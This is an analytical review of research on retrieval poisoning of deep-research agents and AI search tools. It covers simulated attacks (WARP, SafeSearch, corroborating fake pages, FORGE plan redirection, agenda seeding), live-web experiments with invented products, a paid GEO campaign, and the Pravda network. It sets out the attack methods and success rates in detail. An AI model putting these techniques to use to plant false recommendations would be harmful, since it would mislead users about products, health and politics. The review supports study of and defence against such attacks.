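In simulations, adding a sentence to one frequently retrieved page put an invented name into 22% to 37% of the reports that three deep-research agents wrote. This was possible because the agents kept returning to the same pages. Other simulated attacks add new pages that seem to confirm each other or that change what the agent searches for next, so they don't need a recurring page. These experiments all ran on test systems, so they don't show how often the same attacks would work on a commercial product.

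### Why recurrence matters to an attacker

Someone who wants to promote a fake dating app doesn't know what users will ask or what the agent will search for. A thread that comes up however people phrase the question is therefore a much more reliable target than a new page written to match one particular search.

When Zhang and colleagues altered one page per topic, the planted text reached Co-STORM in 60.6% of runs, and 50.6% of the reports from those runs contained the invented name. The overall probability of a mention is P(mention) = P(exposure) × P(mention, given exposure) = 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307, which matches the 30.7% they measured over all runs. At that rate, about 307 of every 1,000 people asking similar questions would get a report containing the invented name.

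Now suppose that no page recurs often, and that each altered page reaches the agent on only 5% of questions, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n altered pages reaches the agent on a given question is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ. The attacker would need about 18 pages to match one page that reaches the agent on 60% of questions. If no two of the pages came up for the same question, 12 would be enough. If they tended to come up together, it would take more than 18. In each case the attacker has more text to place, and moderators have more chances to notice it.

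Repeated searching also raises exposure. If each search had a 10% chance of returning a certain page, nine independent searches would return it at least once in 61% of runs. Real searches within a run are similar, so the increase is probably smaller. Agents that read few pages can still be exposed. OmniThink retrieved only about six different pages per question, compared with 28 for STORM, but the altered page still reached it in 57% of runs.

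### How the simulation worked

Zhang and colleagues call their attack WARP, short for Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning. They tested it without changing any page on the live web, by putting software between the agents and the search service. When a search returned the target page, the software added the planted text before passing the result to the agent. The researchers couldn't force exposure, because the software added nothing unless a search returned the page.

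The simulated attacks used the same 176 questions on 11 topics as the recurrence measurements. For each agent and topic, the target was the user-generated page that the agent had retrieved most often in runs without an attack. The planted text promoted something that doesn't exist, such as a made-up restaurant or app, and was relevant to the whole topic rather than to a single question.

In the main test, the agents received only search snippets of about 25 words, to which the software added about 13 words. The researchers altered one page, three pages, or every page in the same section of a site as the page that appeared most often, such as one subreddit (a Reddit community).

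| Agent | Pages altered | Exposure | Mention, given exposure | Mention, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | One | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| Co-STORM | Three | 66.1% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| Co-STORM | Part of a site | 66.7% | 61.0% | 40.7% |
| STORM | One | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| STORM | Three | 87.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
| STORM | Part of a site | 90.3% | 56.9% | 51.4% |
| OmniThink | One | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
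| OmniThink | Three | 78.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |
| OmniThink | Part of a site | 86.4% | 23.1% | 20.0% |

Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that 38% to 51% of reports cited the planted text, but that range matches the share of reports that mentioned the invented name when the agent had been exposed to the text. Across all runs, 22% to 37% of reports mentioned the name. They describe the range correctly in their introduction, but Luo and colleagues repeat the abstract's version.

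Even the overall figures may be slightly high. STORM's percentages fit a total of 143 questions, not 176, which suggests the calculation leaves out the 33 questions about supplements, for which STORM never received the planted text. Counting them would lower its exposure with one altered page from 76% to 62% and overall mention rate from 37% to 30%.

Zhang and colleagues report that Co-STORM cited the altered page in 100% of exposed runs, but only about half of those reports mentioned the name. They attribute the citation rate to the text entering the agent's knowledge base, the internal store from which it writes the report.

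Altering more pages didn't always help the attacker. OmniThink's exposure was highest, but its mention rate lowest, when the researchers altered a whole part of a site. Because OmniThink keeps only the most relevant passages, it may have dropped the planted sentence more often when that sentence came from a less relevant thread.

### Some topics were easier to manipulate

Once the text had reached an agent, its effect varied greatly by topic. The table shows how often agents mentioned the invented name in exposed runs when the researchers altered one page.

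| Topic | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives to AAA roadside assistance | 66.7% | 100% | 45.0% |
| Brunch in Detroit | 88.9% | 70.0% | 30.0% |
| Dating apps | 72.7% | 81.8% | 40.0% |
| Mexican food near Austin | 62.5% | 27.3% | 50.0% |
| Antivirus software | 50.0% | 60.0% | 20.0% |
| Cancelling Comcast Xfinity | 41.2% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| Cancelling Amazon Prime | 28.6% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
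| Cryptocurrency investments | 30.0% | 0% | 22.2% |
| Comparison of two vacuum cleaners | 14.3% | 18.2% | no exposure |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that an invented roadside service fits naturally into a discussion of alternatives to AAA, and that the model may be less likely to accept an unknown cryptocurrency. The low rates for vacuum cleaners also make sense, since a question about which of two products is better gives the model little reason to mention a third.

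The two supplement topics had almost no recurring forum pages. They are missing from the table because almost no run on them led to exposure.

Most of these percentages come from very few runs. STORM's 81.8% for dating apps is nine of 11 reports, so one report more or less would change it by nine points.

These figures are uncertain. For the Xfinity questions, the researchers also tested versions of the text ranging from about eight to 131 words. With 13 words, Co-STORM mentioned the name in 13 of 18 exposed runs (72%), compared with seven of 17 (41%) in the main test for the same topic and length. Differences in wording or chance could explain the gap.

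Lengthening the text from eight words to about 21 raised the share of exposed runs that mentioned the name from 15% to 100% for Co-STORM and from 43% to 89% for STORM. Longer text brought little or no further gain. OmniThink stayed between 25% and 50% at every length, probably because its selection of passages was the main obstacle.

For vacuum cleaners, OmniThink had retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions, which made the video the obvious target. But the agent was never exposed to the altered content in the attack runs. The search results may have changed by then, or the software may have failed to recognise the video's address. If the results did change, even a page with perfect recurrence can soon become a poor target.

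### When the agent reads the whole thread

A 13-word addition makes up about a third of the resulting snippet. To test whether planted text would still influence the agents within a full page, Zhang and colleagues gave them complete archived Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long. They added about 130 words to the end of three pages per topic.

| Agent | Exposure | Mention, given exposure | Mention, all runs |
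|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 35.7% | 52.5% | 18.8% |
| STORM | 75.6% | 40.6% | 30.7% |
| OmniThink | 61.7% | 29.7% | 18.3% |

The planted text made up at most 4% of what the agents retrieved in a typical exposed run, but it still had a substantial effect. Zhang and colleagues compare these figures with those from the snippet test in which they altered one page, and find similar rates for Co-STORM and a modest fall for the other two agents. A fairer comparison is with the snippet test that also used three pages, where the mention rate among exposed runs was 9 to 12 percentage points higher for each agent. So full pages diluted the attack, even though the planted text was ten times longer.

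The full-page test is probably the better guide to what a real comment could do. The snippet test assumes that the search engine would choose the attacker's sentence for its short extract, but a new comment at the bottom of a long thread may never appear there. The researchers call placing the text at the end a conservative choice. That is true for full pages, where an agent may cut off the end, but in the snippet test the software guaranteed that the agent would see the sentence.

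### A test with more varied questions

Zhang and colleagues also tested Co-STORM with search snippets on 460 questions they adapted from Reddit posts about supplements and experimental compounds. Most of the substances lack approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. The planted text recommended a compound that doesn't exist.

The text reached the agent for 99 questions (21.5%), and 46 reports mentioned the invented compound. That is 10% of all reports and 46.5% of those where the text reached the agent. The 46.5% is close to the 50.6% in the main test, so almost all of the fall in success came from the text reaching the agent less often. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the greater variety of questions, which is what the formula would predict.

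The paper describes the attack as altering a single page, but doesn't specify whether it was the same page for all 460 questions. If one page affected a fifth of such varied questions, that would be strong evidence that the agent relies on a few sources. If a different page was altered for each question, the result would show only that the agent often repeats planted text when it retrieves it.

A rate of 10% can still matter in medicine, because a reader considering an unapproved substance may have few reliable sources to check.

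### How far the results apply to other agents

The experiment is good evidence that these three agents don't check where a recommendation came from, but it is weaker evidence of how often a real attack would succeed.

- **The model was old and small.** All three agents wrote with GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model than those in current products.
- **The topics favoured the attack.** They were the same forum-friendly ones as in the recurrence test.
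- **The targets came from the agents' own logs.** A real attacker would have to guess them from ordinary searches, which may return different pages.
- **The planted text was written with most of the questions in view.** The researchers held back 20% of each topic's questions at the final rewriting stage, but they don't report separate results for those.

The researchers didn't attack any commercial agent, because that would have meant publishing false text on the live web. Judging by the pages these agents cite, exposure seems possible with Gemini Deep Research and less certain with OpenAI's product. How often either would repeat a planted name is unknown.

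### What different attackers can do

WARP needs an attacker who can add to someone else's page. Other attacks require different access. Luo and colleagues sort attacks into seven levels of access and count how many of 34 studies of attacks, defences and related risks consider each level. Some studies consider more than one.

| Level | What the attacker can do | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | No attacker: the system makes the error by itself | 1 |
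| C1 | Publish new pages | 23 |
| C2 | Edit or add to existing pages that belong to others | 3 |
| C3 | Insert entries into search results, for example through advertisements | 2 |
| C4 | Send requests to the agent directly | 5 |
| C5 | Observe the agent's searches or network traffic | 2 |
| C6 | Control a supplier, such as a search service or crawler | 0 |

A C2 attacker can use a page that already ranks well, while a C1 attacker first has to get search engines to show a new one. Most research is still about new pages, and it often leaves out the problem of getting them retrieved.

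### One unreliable site among real results

*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) added one unreliable website to the agent's first set of real search results, which is C3 access. Because this guaranteed exposure, the reported success rates correspond to the second factor in the formula and don't measure how often such a site would come up.

The study tested 17 models on 300 cases, divided equally among advertising, biased content, harmful output, prompt injection and misinformation. With GPT-4.1-mini, the attack succeeded in 90.5% of cases when the software searched once for the user's exact words, 77.8% when the model could make its own searches, and 57.4% when it worked as a simple deep-research agent. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 making its own searches, the attack succeeded in 4.6% of cases.

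The rates are high partly because the researchers kept only cases that had already worked on a small model, Qwen3-8B. But all the models faced the same sites, so the differences between them still suggest that WARP's results with GPT-4o-mini may not hold for stronger models.

More searching made the attack less effective. The attack succeeded in 49.9% of cases when GPT-4.1-mini had to search three times, and in 36.7% when it had to search nine times. The unreliable site appeared only in the first search, so each later search added reliable evidence. A page could also recur in later searches, which might weaken this protection.

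Deep research also protected far better against hidden instructions (prompt injection) than against false information. For GPT-4.1-mini, the success rate of prompt injection fell from 88.9% with the single search to 9.4% with deep research, while the success rate of misinformation fell only from 96.7% to 77.2%. An agent can learn to ignore commands in a web page, but it can't do research if it also ignores the page's factual claims.

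### Pages that seem to confirm each other

A careful reader might trust a product more if a review, a ranking and a test report all praise it. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether attackers can exploit this. The researchers built a collection of 72,039 real web pages and added 770 pages promoting 154 invented brands, five per brand. This is C1 access, but the collection was closed, so the new pages didn't have to compete with the whole web.

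The researchers presented the same false claims at three levels. At the first, pages simply asserted them. At the second, the claims appeared in plausible guides and rankings. At the third, the pages also contained apparent support such as ratings, certificates and user feedback. Ten models answered 120 shopping questions at each level, with up to ten rounds of searching and reading.

When a model saw an invented brand, it recommended it 43% of the time on average at the first level, 48% at the second and 51% at the third. The rate rose from the first level to the third for eight of the ten models. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 29.7% to 51.6%, while Kimi-K3 barely changed, going from 37.5% to 35.9%.

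These rates leave out questions where the model never saw an invented brand. At the first level, most of the rates are exact multiples of 1/64, which suggests that the model saw an invented brand in about 64 of the 120 questions. If so, the average over all questions was closer to 23% than 43%.

The models also became worse at recognising bad evidence. On a scale from 0 to 2, their average score fell from 1.02 at the first level to 0.33 at the third. Bi and colleagues call this the corroboration trap. Unless the prompt told them to be cautious, the agents obtained independent evidence about an invented brand in only about 2% of exposed runs.

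The third level changed the type of page as well as the amount of apparent support. For example, more pages looked official. The experiment therefore shows that a claim presented convincingly works better than a bare claim, but not how much of the effect came from pages seeming to agree.

Bi and colleagues compared a single search with searching over several rounds for two models, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B. They recommended fewer invented brands when they searched over several rounds, even on questions where both methods exposed them to those brands. But the models were hardly better at identifying the evidence as unreliable. The extra pages may have given them more real brands to recommend without helping them detect the fake ones.

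### Documents that redirect later searches

The attacks so far mainly affect what an agent concludes from its sources. In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether documents an agent reads early can also change what it investigates. For each of 25 research questions, they wrote up to five documents that built towards a false conclusion, each relying on claims in the others. In the web version of the test, these documents competed with real search results to be among the pages the agent read.

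Their measure is the share of the report's claims that match the planted documents, with more influential types of claim counting for more:

score = total weight of matching claims / total weight of all claims.

A plain factual claim has a weight of 4, a claim about causes 7, and a claim that frames the whole subject 8. If a report made one of each and only the framing claim matched, the score would be 8/19, or 42%. The researchers chose these weights themselves and haven't tested them on readers.

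With five planted documents, the average score was 26.4%. It was highest for questions about future trends (35.1%) and lowest for comparisons of methods (14.2%), probably because the structure of that task left less room for a new story. The planted documents also contained uncontroversial statements, so some of the matching claims may have been true.

Pan and colleagues swapped research plans between runs to test whether the extra documents or the changed plan caused the damage. A research plan is the list of smaller questions the agent sets itself.

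| | One document available during research | Five documents available during research |
|---|---|---|
| Plan from a run with one planted document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Plan from a run with five planted documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

With the first plan, adding four more documents made no difference, probably because the agent's searches were rarely about the false story. With the second plan, one document was enough for a higher score. This is good evidence that changing the agent's questions matters more than supplying more false text.

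It fits Ning and colleagues' finding that many new words in follow-up queries had already appeared in earlier results. But the simulation ignored spam filters and website authority, and Pan and colleagues treat their web results as an upper bound.

### Changing what counts as the best product

An attacker can also change the standard an agent uses to compare products. Luo and colleagues call this agenda seeding. Their planted pages described an invented performance measure as important and listed the target product as the best performer on it. The pages contained no instructions to the agent and no claim that the target was the best product overall.

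The researchers invented five products for each of 20 categories and made one product in each category clearly the best by the usual criteria. The target was the third best. A simple research agent then searched a small collection of generated pages in three rounds. It completed 3,520 runs with three models over the whole study, including tests of defences.

Each attack used three new pages. One comparison attack was ordinary GEO, in which the pages praised the target as the best product. The other used the same pages with an added instruction to the AI. In the table, a "well covered" category had 18 honest pages in the collection, and a "thinly covered" category had six.

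| Attack | Target chosen as best, well covered | Target chosen as best, thinly covered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| GEO | 0% | 6% |
| GEO with prompt injection | 5% | 1% |
| Agenda seeding | 16% | 28% |

Each figure covers 100 runs. The agent read the GEO pages in every run and cited them in almost all, but it usually followed the honest pages that contradicted them. No honest page mentioned the invented measure, so none contradicted it. Agenda seeding reduced the share of reports in which the agent chose the truly best product from 100% to 80% when coverage was good and to 64% when it was thin.

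When coverage was thin, Qwen3.8-Flash chose the target in 47.5% of runs, Kimi-K3 in 30% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 7.5%. DeepSeek included the invented measure in all of its reports, but the measure rarely determined the ranking.

GEO's failure here is consistent with the other simulations, because they counted outcomes that are much easier to achieve than first place. Zhang and colleagues counted any mention of a planted name, and Bi and colleagues counted weak recommendations such as "worth considering". Luo and colleagues counted only first place, in a test where the correct answer was clear.

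Their small collection also made it almost certain that an agent would come across a planted page. The three planted pages made up a seventh of all pages on a well-covered category and a third on a thinly covered one. A real product category may have thousands of pages, so the 16% and 28% aren't estimates of success on the open web.

### Which attacks depend on source concentration?

WARP depends on the agent returning to the same pages, because altering one thread otherwise affects few reports. Outsiders must also be able to alter those pages, and they can't alter government pages, for example.

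The attack in *SafeSearch* doesn't depend on concentration, because the researchers placed the site in the search results. Attacks that use new pages don't require an existing page to recur either, and concentration may even hinder them, since established pages that always appear leave fewer places for new ones. A subject dominated by a few forum threads may therefore be easier to manipulate by editing those threads, and a subject with little coverage may be easier to manipulate by publishing new pages.

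New pages can also create concentration. In the agenda-seeding test, only the attacker's pages contained the invented measure, and the agent searched for it by name in 72% of runs with good coverage and 88% with thin coverage. An agent can therefore draw on varied sources for the user's question and still depend on the attacker alone for a question the attacker planted.

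## What happens when planted content is published on the live web

Articles about things that don't exist can appear in AI answers within a day of publication, but they do much worse when other pages already answer the user's question. The best evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who published such articles on public platforms in April 2026 and monitored ten AI search tools. Unlike the simulated attacks, their experiments required a site to accept the text and a search engine to find it. Forum moderators, journalists and researchers have also reported manipulation by supplement companies and by a network of pro-Russian websites, but it is often unclear who placed the text or whether it changed any answers.

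### How hard it is to write on the sites AI tools cite

Liu and colleagues measured publication barriers on 22 platforms that were among the sites the ten tools had cited most often or most widely. They tried to create three accounts per platform and publish up to 20 posts per account, then rated the barriers as low, medium or high.

Fifteen of the 22 platforms had low or medium barriers to both opening an account and posting. Opening an account was easier than posting, with low or medium barriers on 19 platforms, and usually required only a phone number or an email address. On 18 platforms, posts appeared within minutes or with no visible review.

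The other platforms were difficult to publish on. Yahoo publishes only material from partner media. Toutiao, a Chinese news platform, requires an author to have at least 1,000 followers. Reddit, one of the most cited sites, was also among the harder ones because it requires karma and has strict moderation.

These ratings describe what a new, honest account can do, and a manipulator's experience may differ. Moderators may delete promotional posts sooner than harmless ones, but a company can use older accounts that no longer face the limits on newcomers.

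The ratings also describe whole sites rather than the pages that tools cite. Zhang and colleagues point to a page-level estimate by Mochizuki and colleagues, who found that outsiders could easily modify between 7% and 30% of the sources that GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash cited on political questions. The share may well be higher for product questions, where forums matter more.

An AI company decides which sites its tool cites, but the owners of those sites decide who can publish on them. Liu and colleagues use the term "citation–governance gap" for cases where a tool repeatedly cites a site that almost anyone can publish on. Suppose a publishing platform approves an article about a keyboard because it breaks none of the platform's rules, and the next day an AI tool cites it as evidence to someone choosing a keyboard. The platform's reviewers had no reason to check the article's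 test results, and the AI company had no say in whether the article was published.

A heavily cited site with strict controls can be less risky than a moderately cited site with weak ones. A company that owns both the AI tool and the site could more easily fix weak controls, but it doesn't necessarily do so. On Baijiahao, the Baidu platform that Baidu's chatbot cites most, a new account needed only a phone number to publish up to 15 articles a day.

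### Experiments with invented topics

To test whether new posts reach AI answers, Liu and colleagues published 27 articles, one per topic on each of nine platforms that the tools had often cited. The three topics were an invented engineering protocol, an invented keyboard, and the real question of whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. Each article contained made-up names and figures as markers.

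Before publishing, the researchers checked that none of the ten tools knew anything about the invented topics or used the markers. They then asked each tool five questions about each topic every day for a week.

| | Invented protocol | Invented keyboard | Opinion question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that cited an article | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Answers citing an article, from a tool's first citation onward | 62.9% | 36.4% | 18.8% |
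| Answers repeating a marker, from a tool's first citation onward | 32.2% | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| Answers citing an article, all tools over the whole week (estimate) | 39% | 9% | 5% |

The two middle rows leave out tools that never cited an article and the days before a tool's first citation, so they show what happens once a tool has found the articles, but not how likely it is to find them. Across all 1,004 answers, 17.5% cited an article and 7.5% repeated a marker. The last row assumes that these answers were split evenly among the three topics.

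The tools also differed in how often they repeated content from the articles they found. Once Doubao had found the protocol articles, it repeated a marker in 23 of 35 answers. Perplexity cited the articles in 13 of 35 answers but never repeated a marker. ChatGPT cited them in 7 of 20 answers and repeated a marker in 2.

An invented topic makes it easy to tell where a claim came from. If no tool or web page mentioned an institute before the articles appeared, and a tool names it a day later, the name almost certainly came from the articles. With a real topic, a tool could have found the same claim on any of thousands of pages.

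But inventing the protocol also left the planted pages without competition. Someone who asks what the protocol is has to use its name, and only the planted pages contain that name, so the tool can either rely on them or report that it found nothing. The keyboard was also fictional, but far fewer answers cited it, probably because the tool can recommend real products when someone asks which keyboard to buy. The high rates for the protocol therefore overstate how well planted articles would do on a contested question. The experiment can't confirm that competition caused the difference, because it had only one topic of each type and the questions differed in other ways too.

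The result wasn't limited to the protocol. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with ten more invented things, including a snack shop, a television programme and a theme park. They published three articles about each, using the platforms that had worked best. Nine of the ten topics reached at least one tool. Of 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited one of the articles and 28.8% repeated a marker.

The only failure involved a storage box whose name the tools misread as something else. This fits the idea that success depended on the tools searching for the exact name. The new topics were more ordinary than an engineering protocol, but a question about a snack shop that doesn't exist still has no competing sources.

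A person who sees an advertisement for an unknown supplement or investment firm may ask an AI tool about it by name. If the seller wrote every page that mentions the name, the tool's answer could rest entirely on the seller's claims.

### Choice of site, number of posts and deletion

The choice of site affected how soon an article was visible. Liu and colleagues wrote pairs of articles about five real but rarely visited travel destinations. The articles in each pair had the same structure and length but made conflicting claims. The researchers published one on a site that the tools often cited and the other on one they seldom or never cited.

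The article on the favoured site appeared in an AI answer first in all five pairs. If both articles in each pair had been equally likely to appear first, this would have happened about 3% of the time (½⁵). The researchers then added more articles on the unfavoured sites. In the best case, a tool picked one up only after there were 20 articles. On a self-hosted WordPress site, 40 articles produced no citation within a week.

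These results don't show that one post on a favoured site is as effective as 20 elsewhere, because the test recorded when the first sign of an article appeared, not how often tools used it afterwards. The researchers also didn't try every topic on every site. Search engines may take longer to index a new website, in which case the 40 articles could have appeared later.

Publishing more articles on the same site increased citations, but less than proportionally. In a separate test on Sohu, a Chinese news and publishing platform, a topic with one article received 24 citations across the ten tools, while a topic with 20 articles received 128, or about six per article. The test used a different invented topic for each number of articles, so some of the difference may come from the topics. ChatGPT and Qwen cited none of the Sohu articles.

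Deleting the articles didn't immediately remove them from answers. The researchers deleted all 27 original articles after 11 days and kept asking questions for four more days. Citations of the opinion articles had disappeared by the first day after deletion, but Doubao was still citing the protocol articles on the fourth. Cached copies or slow updates to the search index could explain this. The test was too short to show how long deleted text can keep appearing in answers, but while it does, users can't open the cited page to check it.

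None of these experiments tested adding text to a page that agents already retrieve, the attack that depends most directly on source concentration. Liu and colleagues published new pages, didn't use them to test Reddit, and queried ordinary AI search tools rather than deep-research agents. The simulation by Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how long a planted comment would survive moderation, so it is unknown how often a real comment on a popular thread would last long enough to influence reports.

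### Buying visibility from a GEO firm

Companies can hire firms to do this work. Liu and colleagues found 13 that advertised GEO services, eight for the Chinese market and five for the English-language one. The English-language firms' published entry prices ranged from $29 to $2,500 a month. According to the study's table, all 13 offered to write or rewrite content, and most also monitored how often AI tools mentioned a client.

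According to the study's text, three firms offer to post content across several platforms, but its table lists six, all of them Chinese. The counts cover advertised services and don't show how well any firm's methods work.

The researchers bought a $14 package to follow one order from payment to AI answer, and asked the vendor to promote an imaging technique they had invented. The vendor delivered 13 posts on five platforms within 28 minutes of payment. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts on Sohu and repeated several of the invented terms, which no tool had used before the purchase.

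This is unusually good evidence for a single case, because the researchers could trace the text from the order to the answer. It doesn't show how often such orders work. The vendor targeted Chinese platforms, only one tool's response was confirmed, and nothing else had been written about the technique.

The purchase also shows that barriers for new accounts don't necessarily stop paying customers. Four of the posts were on Toutiao, where a new account would have needed 1,000 followers. The accounts that published the posts had already posted about unrelated businesses, so the vendor may use them for many clients.

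Such services may also have promoted fictional products outside research. Wen and colleagues cite a 2026 entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, in which AI tools in China allegedly recommended fictitious or low-quality products after GEO-style poisoning. An outsider can't establish the cause as firmly as in the $14 purchase without the order, the posts, and the tools' answers before and after the posts.

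### Suspected promotion on a supplement forum

The best-documented reports from Reddit concern r/Biohackers, a community for supplements and experimental drugs. It has about 830,000 members, according to PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You*. In late May 2026, its moderators banned new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They said companies were using the forum to get their products into AI answers, according to Koebler's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (2026).

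The moderators mostly inferred this from patterns in the posts. They described vague questions designed to start an argument, brand names worked into the replies, and accounts with histories that made them look like ordinary users. In *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts*, one moderator told Jacobs that spotting these campaigns had become "pattern recognition", and worried about punishing innocent people. The restrictions still allow peptide discussion in weekly group threads.

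*It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, from 404 Media, describes an example from a moderator. A user asked for advice about cholesterol and posted screenshots from an app that tracks peptide doses. After people commented, the user added a link to the app. The moderator believed the app's creators had started the thread and used bots for some of the comments.

This was quite plausibly covert advertising. The evidence that it was meant to influence AI answers is weaker, since the same thread would also advertise the app to hundreds of thousands of human readers. None of these reports documents an AI answer that changed because of the posts. They are good evidence that moderators were under pressure from promotional content, but not that the content influenced AI tools.

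Zhang and colleagues write that a supplement community recognised the attack and changed its moderation after publicity about their research. The article they cite, by Koebler, appeared on 3 June and described a ban from the previous week, while 404 Media didn't cover the research until 15 June. The moderators may have seen an earlier draft, but they publicly attributed the ban to the companies' behaviour and a surge of interest in peptides. The ban is therefore better treated as a separate observation than as a response to the study.

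Reddit says it has long experience removing manipulated content. Kumari's *Why AI-generated spam is becoming a bigger threat to online communities* gives the company's figures of about 25,000 spam posts and comments detected per day and nearly two million fake votes cancelled. These figures count only what Reddit caught, so they don't measure how many planted comments it missed, especially ones that read like ordinary recommendations.

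Planted text can last a long time on an open site. Zhang and colleagues mention an editor of Chinese Wikipedia who wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history that went unnoticed for more than a decade. The case, which came to light in 2022, shows that moderation can fail for years on subjects few people know well, though it wasn't an attempt to influence AI search.

### The Pravda network

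The most disputed case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republishes and translates pro-Russian material. It is unrelated to the newspaper of the same name. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the network has about 150 domains and published roughly 3.6 million articles in 2024.

*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) argues that the network exists to influence chatbots rather than human readers. Sadeghi and Blachez work for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks misinformation. When NewsGuard audited ten chatbots, 33.5% of answers repeated a false claim the network had spread, 48.2% identified the claim as false, and 18.2% were inconclusive.

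Six weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller problem. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 questions each, four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 supported a false claim (5%) and 34 cited a Pravda site (8%). Only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

Later in 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a British think tank, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages (Maristany de las Casas, *Talking points*, 2025). ISD found that 18% of the answers contained material attributed to the Russian state (*Popular chatbots are citing Russian state propaganda*, 2025).

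| Audit | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Repeated a false claim spread by the network | 33.5% |
| NewsGuard | Linked to a Pravda story | 12% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Supported a false claim | 5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Cited a Pravda site | 8% |
| ISD | Contained Russian state-attributed content | 18% |

Unlike the other figures, ISD's covers Russian state sources in general. An answer can cite such a source without endorsing it, for example to report Moscow's position in peace talks. *AI chatbots are spewing Russian propaganda, study finds* (Desmarais, 2025) blurs the distinction between citing and endorsing by describing the result as propaganda being present in one in five answers.

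The other two audits disagree much less about links than about false claims. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reported that 56 of the 450 chatbot answers in NewsGuard's audit (12%) linked to Pravda stories, which is fairly close to the 8% in the later audit. But about 151 of NewsGuard's answers (33.5%) repeated a false claim, so at least 95 repeated one without linking to the network. The chatbots may have read Pravda pages without citing them, or found the claims elsewhere. Either way, the 33.5% doesn't measure the influence of Pravda pages alone.

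The wording of the questions may explain part of the gap, because a chatbot is more likely to repeat a false claim when the question assumes it is true. Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* reports that NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had banned the social network Truth Social. He had not, but six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked whether Zelenskyy had banned it, and no answer cited a Pravda site, according to their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025).

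Time may also have helped, because by the second audit the chatbots could find articles debunking the claims that NewsGuard had publicised. In November 2025, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) published an informal retest in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected the Truth Social claim and linked to fact-checkers. This fits the idea that a planted story works only until better pages appear, though a few queries can't establish it.

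Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, which makes the audit hard to check. They say NewsGuard counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation as if they had repeated it. This criticism is less convincing, because NewsGuard's breakdown has a separate category for answers that identified the claims as false.

### Deliberate seeding or data voids?

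Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to data voids, subjects that reliable sources barely cover. When a chatbot searches for such a subject, it may find little except unreliable pages. The rival explanation is "LLM grooming", in which someone floods the web with false claims so that AI systems will repeat them.

The main evidence for data voids is the kind of question that led to a Pravda citation.

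| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Three widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| Five claims taken from NewsGuard | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Five obscure claims found in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (13%) |

Pravda sites never appeared when mainstream outlets had already covered a claim. The pattern is clear, but it rests on 13 questions. Nearly all the citations came from Copilot, so its search system may explain much of the result.

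The pattern doesn't rule out deliberate seeding. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would produce Pravda citations for many kinds of question, but flooding the web with articles might work only where there is little competition, which would produce the same pattern. A page can be written for grooming and still appear in search results because of a data void.

The evidence about the network's intentions is mixed. Sadeghi and Blachez quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who said in a talk there that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His remark shows that pro-Russian propagandists had the idea of influencing AI, but not that the network was built for that purpose. The American Sunlight Project coined the term "LLM grooming", but its researchers' article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the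 Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, refers only to a "potential intent" to influence chatbots.

Alyukov and colleagues point out that the network translates pro-Russian material in bulk, whether or not other outlets cover the same subject. They would expect a network trying to exploit data voids to concentrate on obscure topics. That is a reasonable argument against careful targeting, but a publisher that produces millions of articles will fill many voids without looking for them.

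Other writers combine the two explanations. Lawfare attributes some chatbot failures to the accidental effect of widely repeated stories and others to deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems. Nina Jankowicz, a disinformation researcher quoted by Pulse-Z, argues that the network benefits from the gap left as other outlets publish less about Ukraine.

### Open pages and missing pages

As in the simulated attacks, planted text can succeed because outsiders can add to a page that AI tools already use, or because hardly any other page answers the question. A site's owner could stop the first kind of attack by restricting edits, while the second should become less effective once reliable sources cover the subject.

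The live experiments with invented topics fit the second explanation best, because the researchers created the data voids themselves, and the $14 purchase fits it for the same reason. But a data void wasn't enough on its own. On one WordPress site, 40 articles went uncited even though few other pages covered the subject. A planted page also had to be somewhere the tools' searches would find it, and open, frequently cited platforms helped with that.

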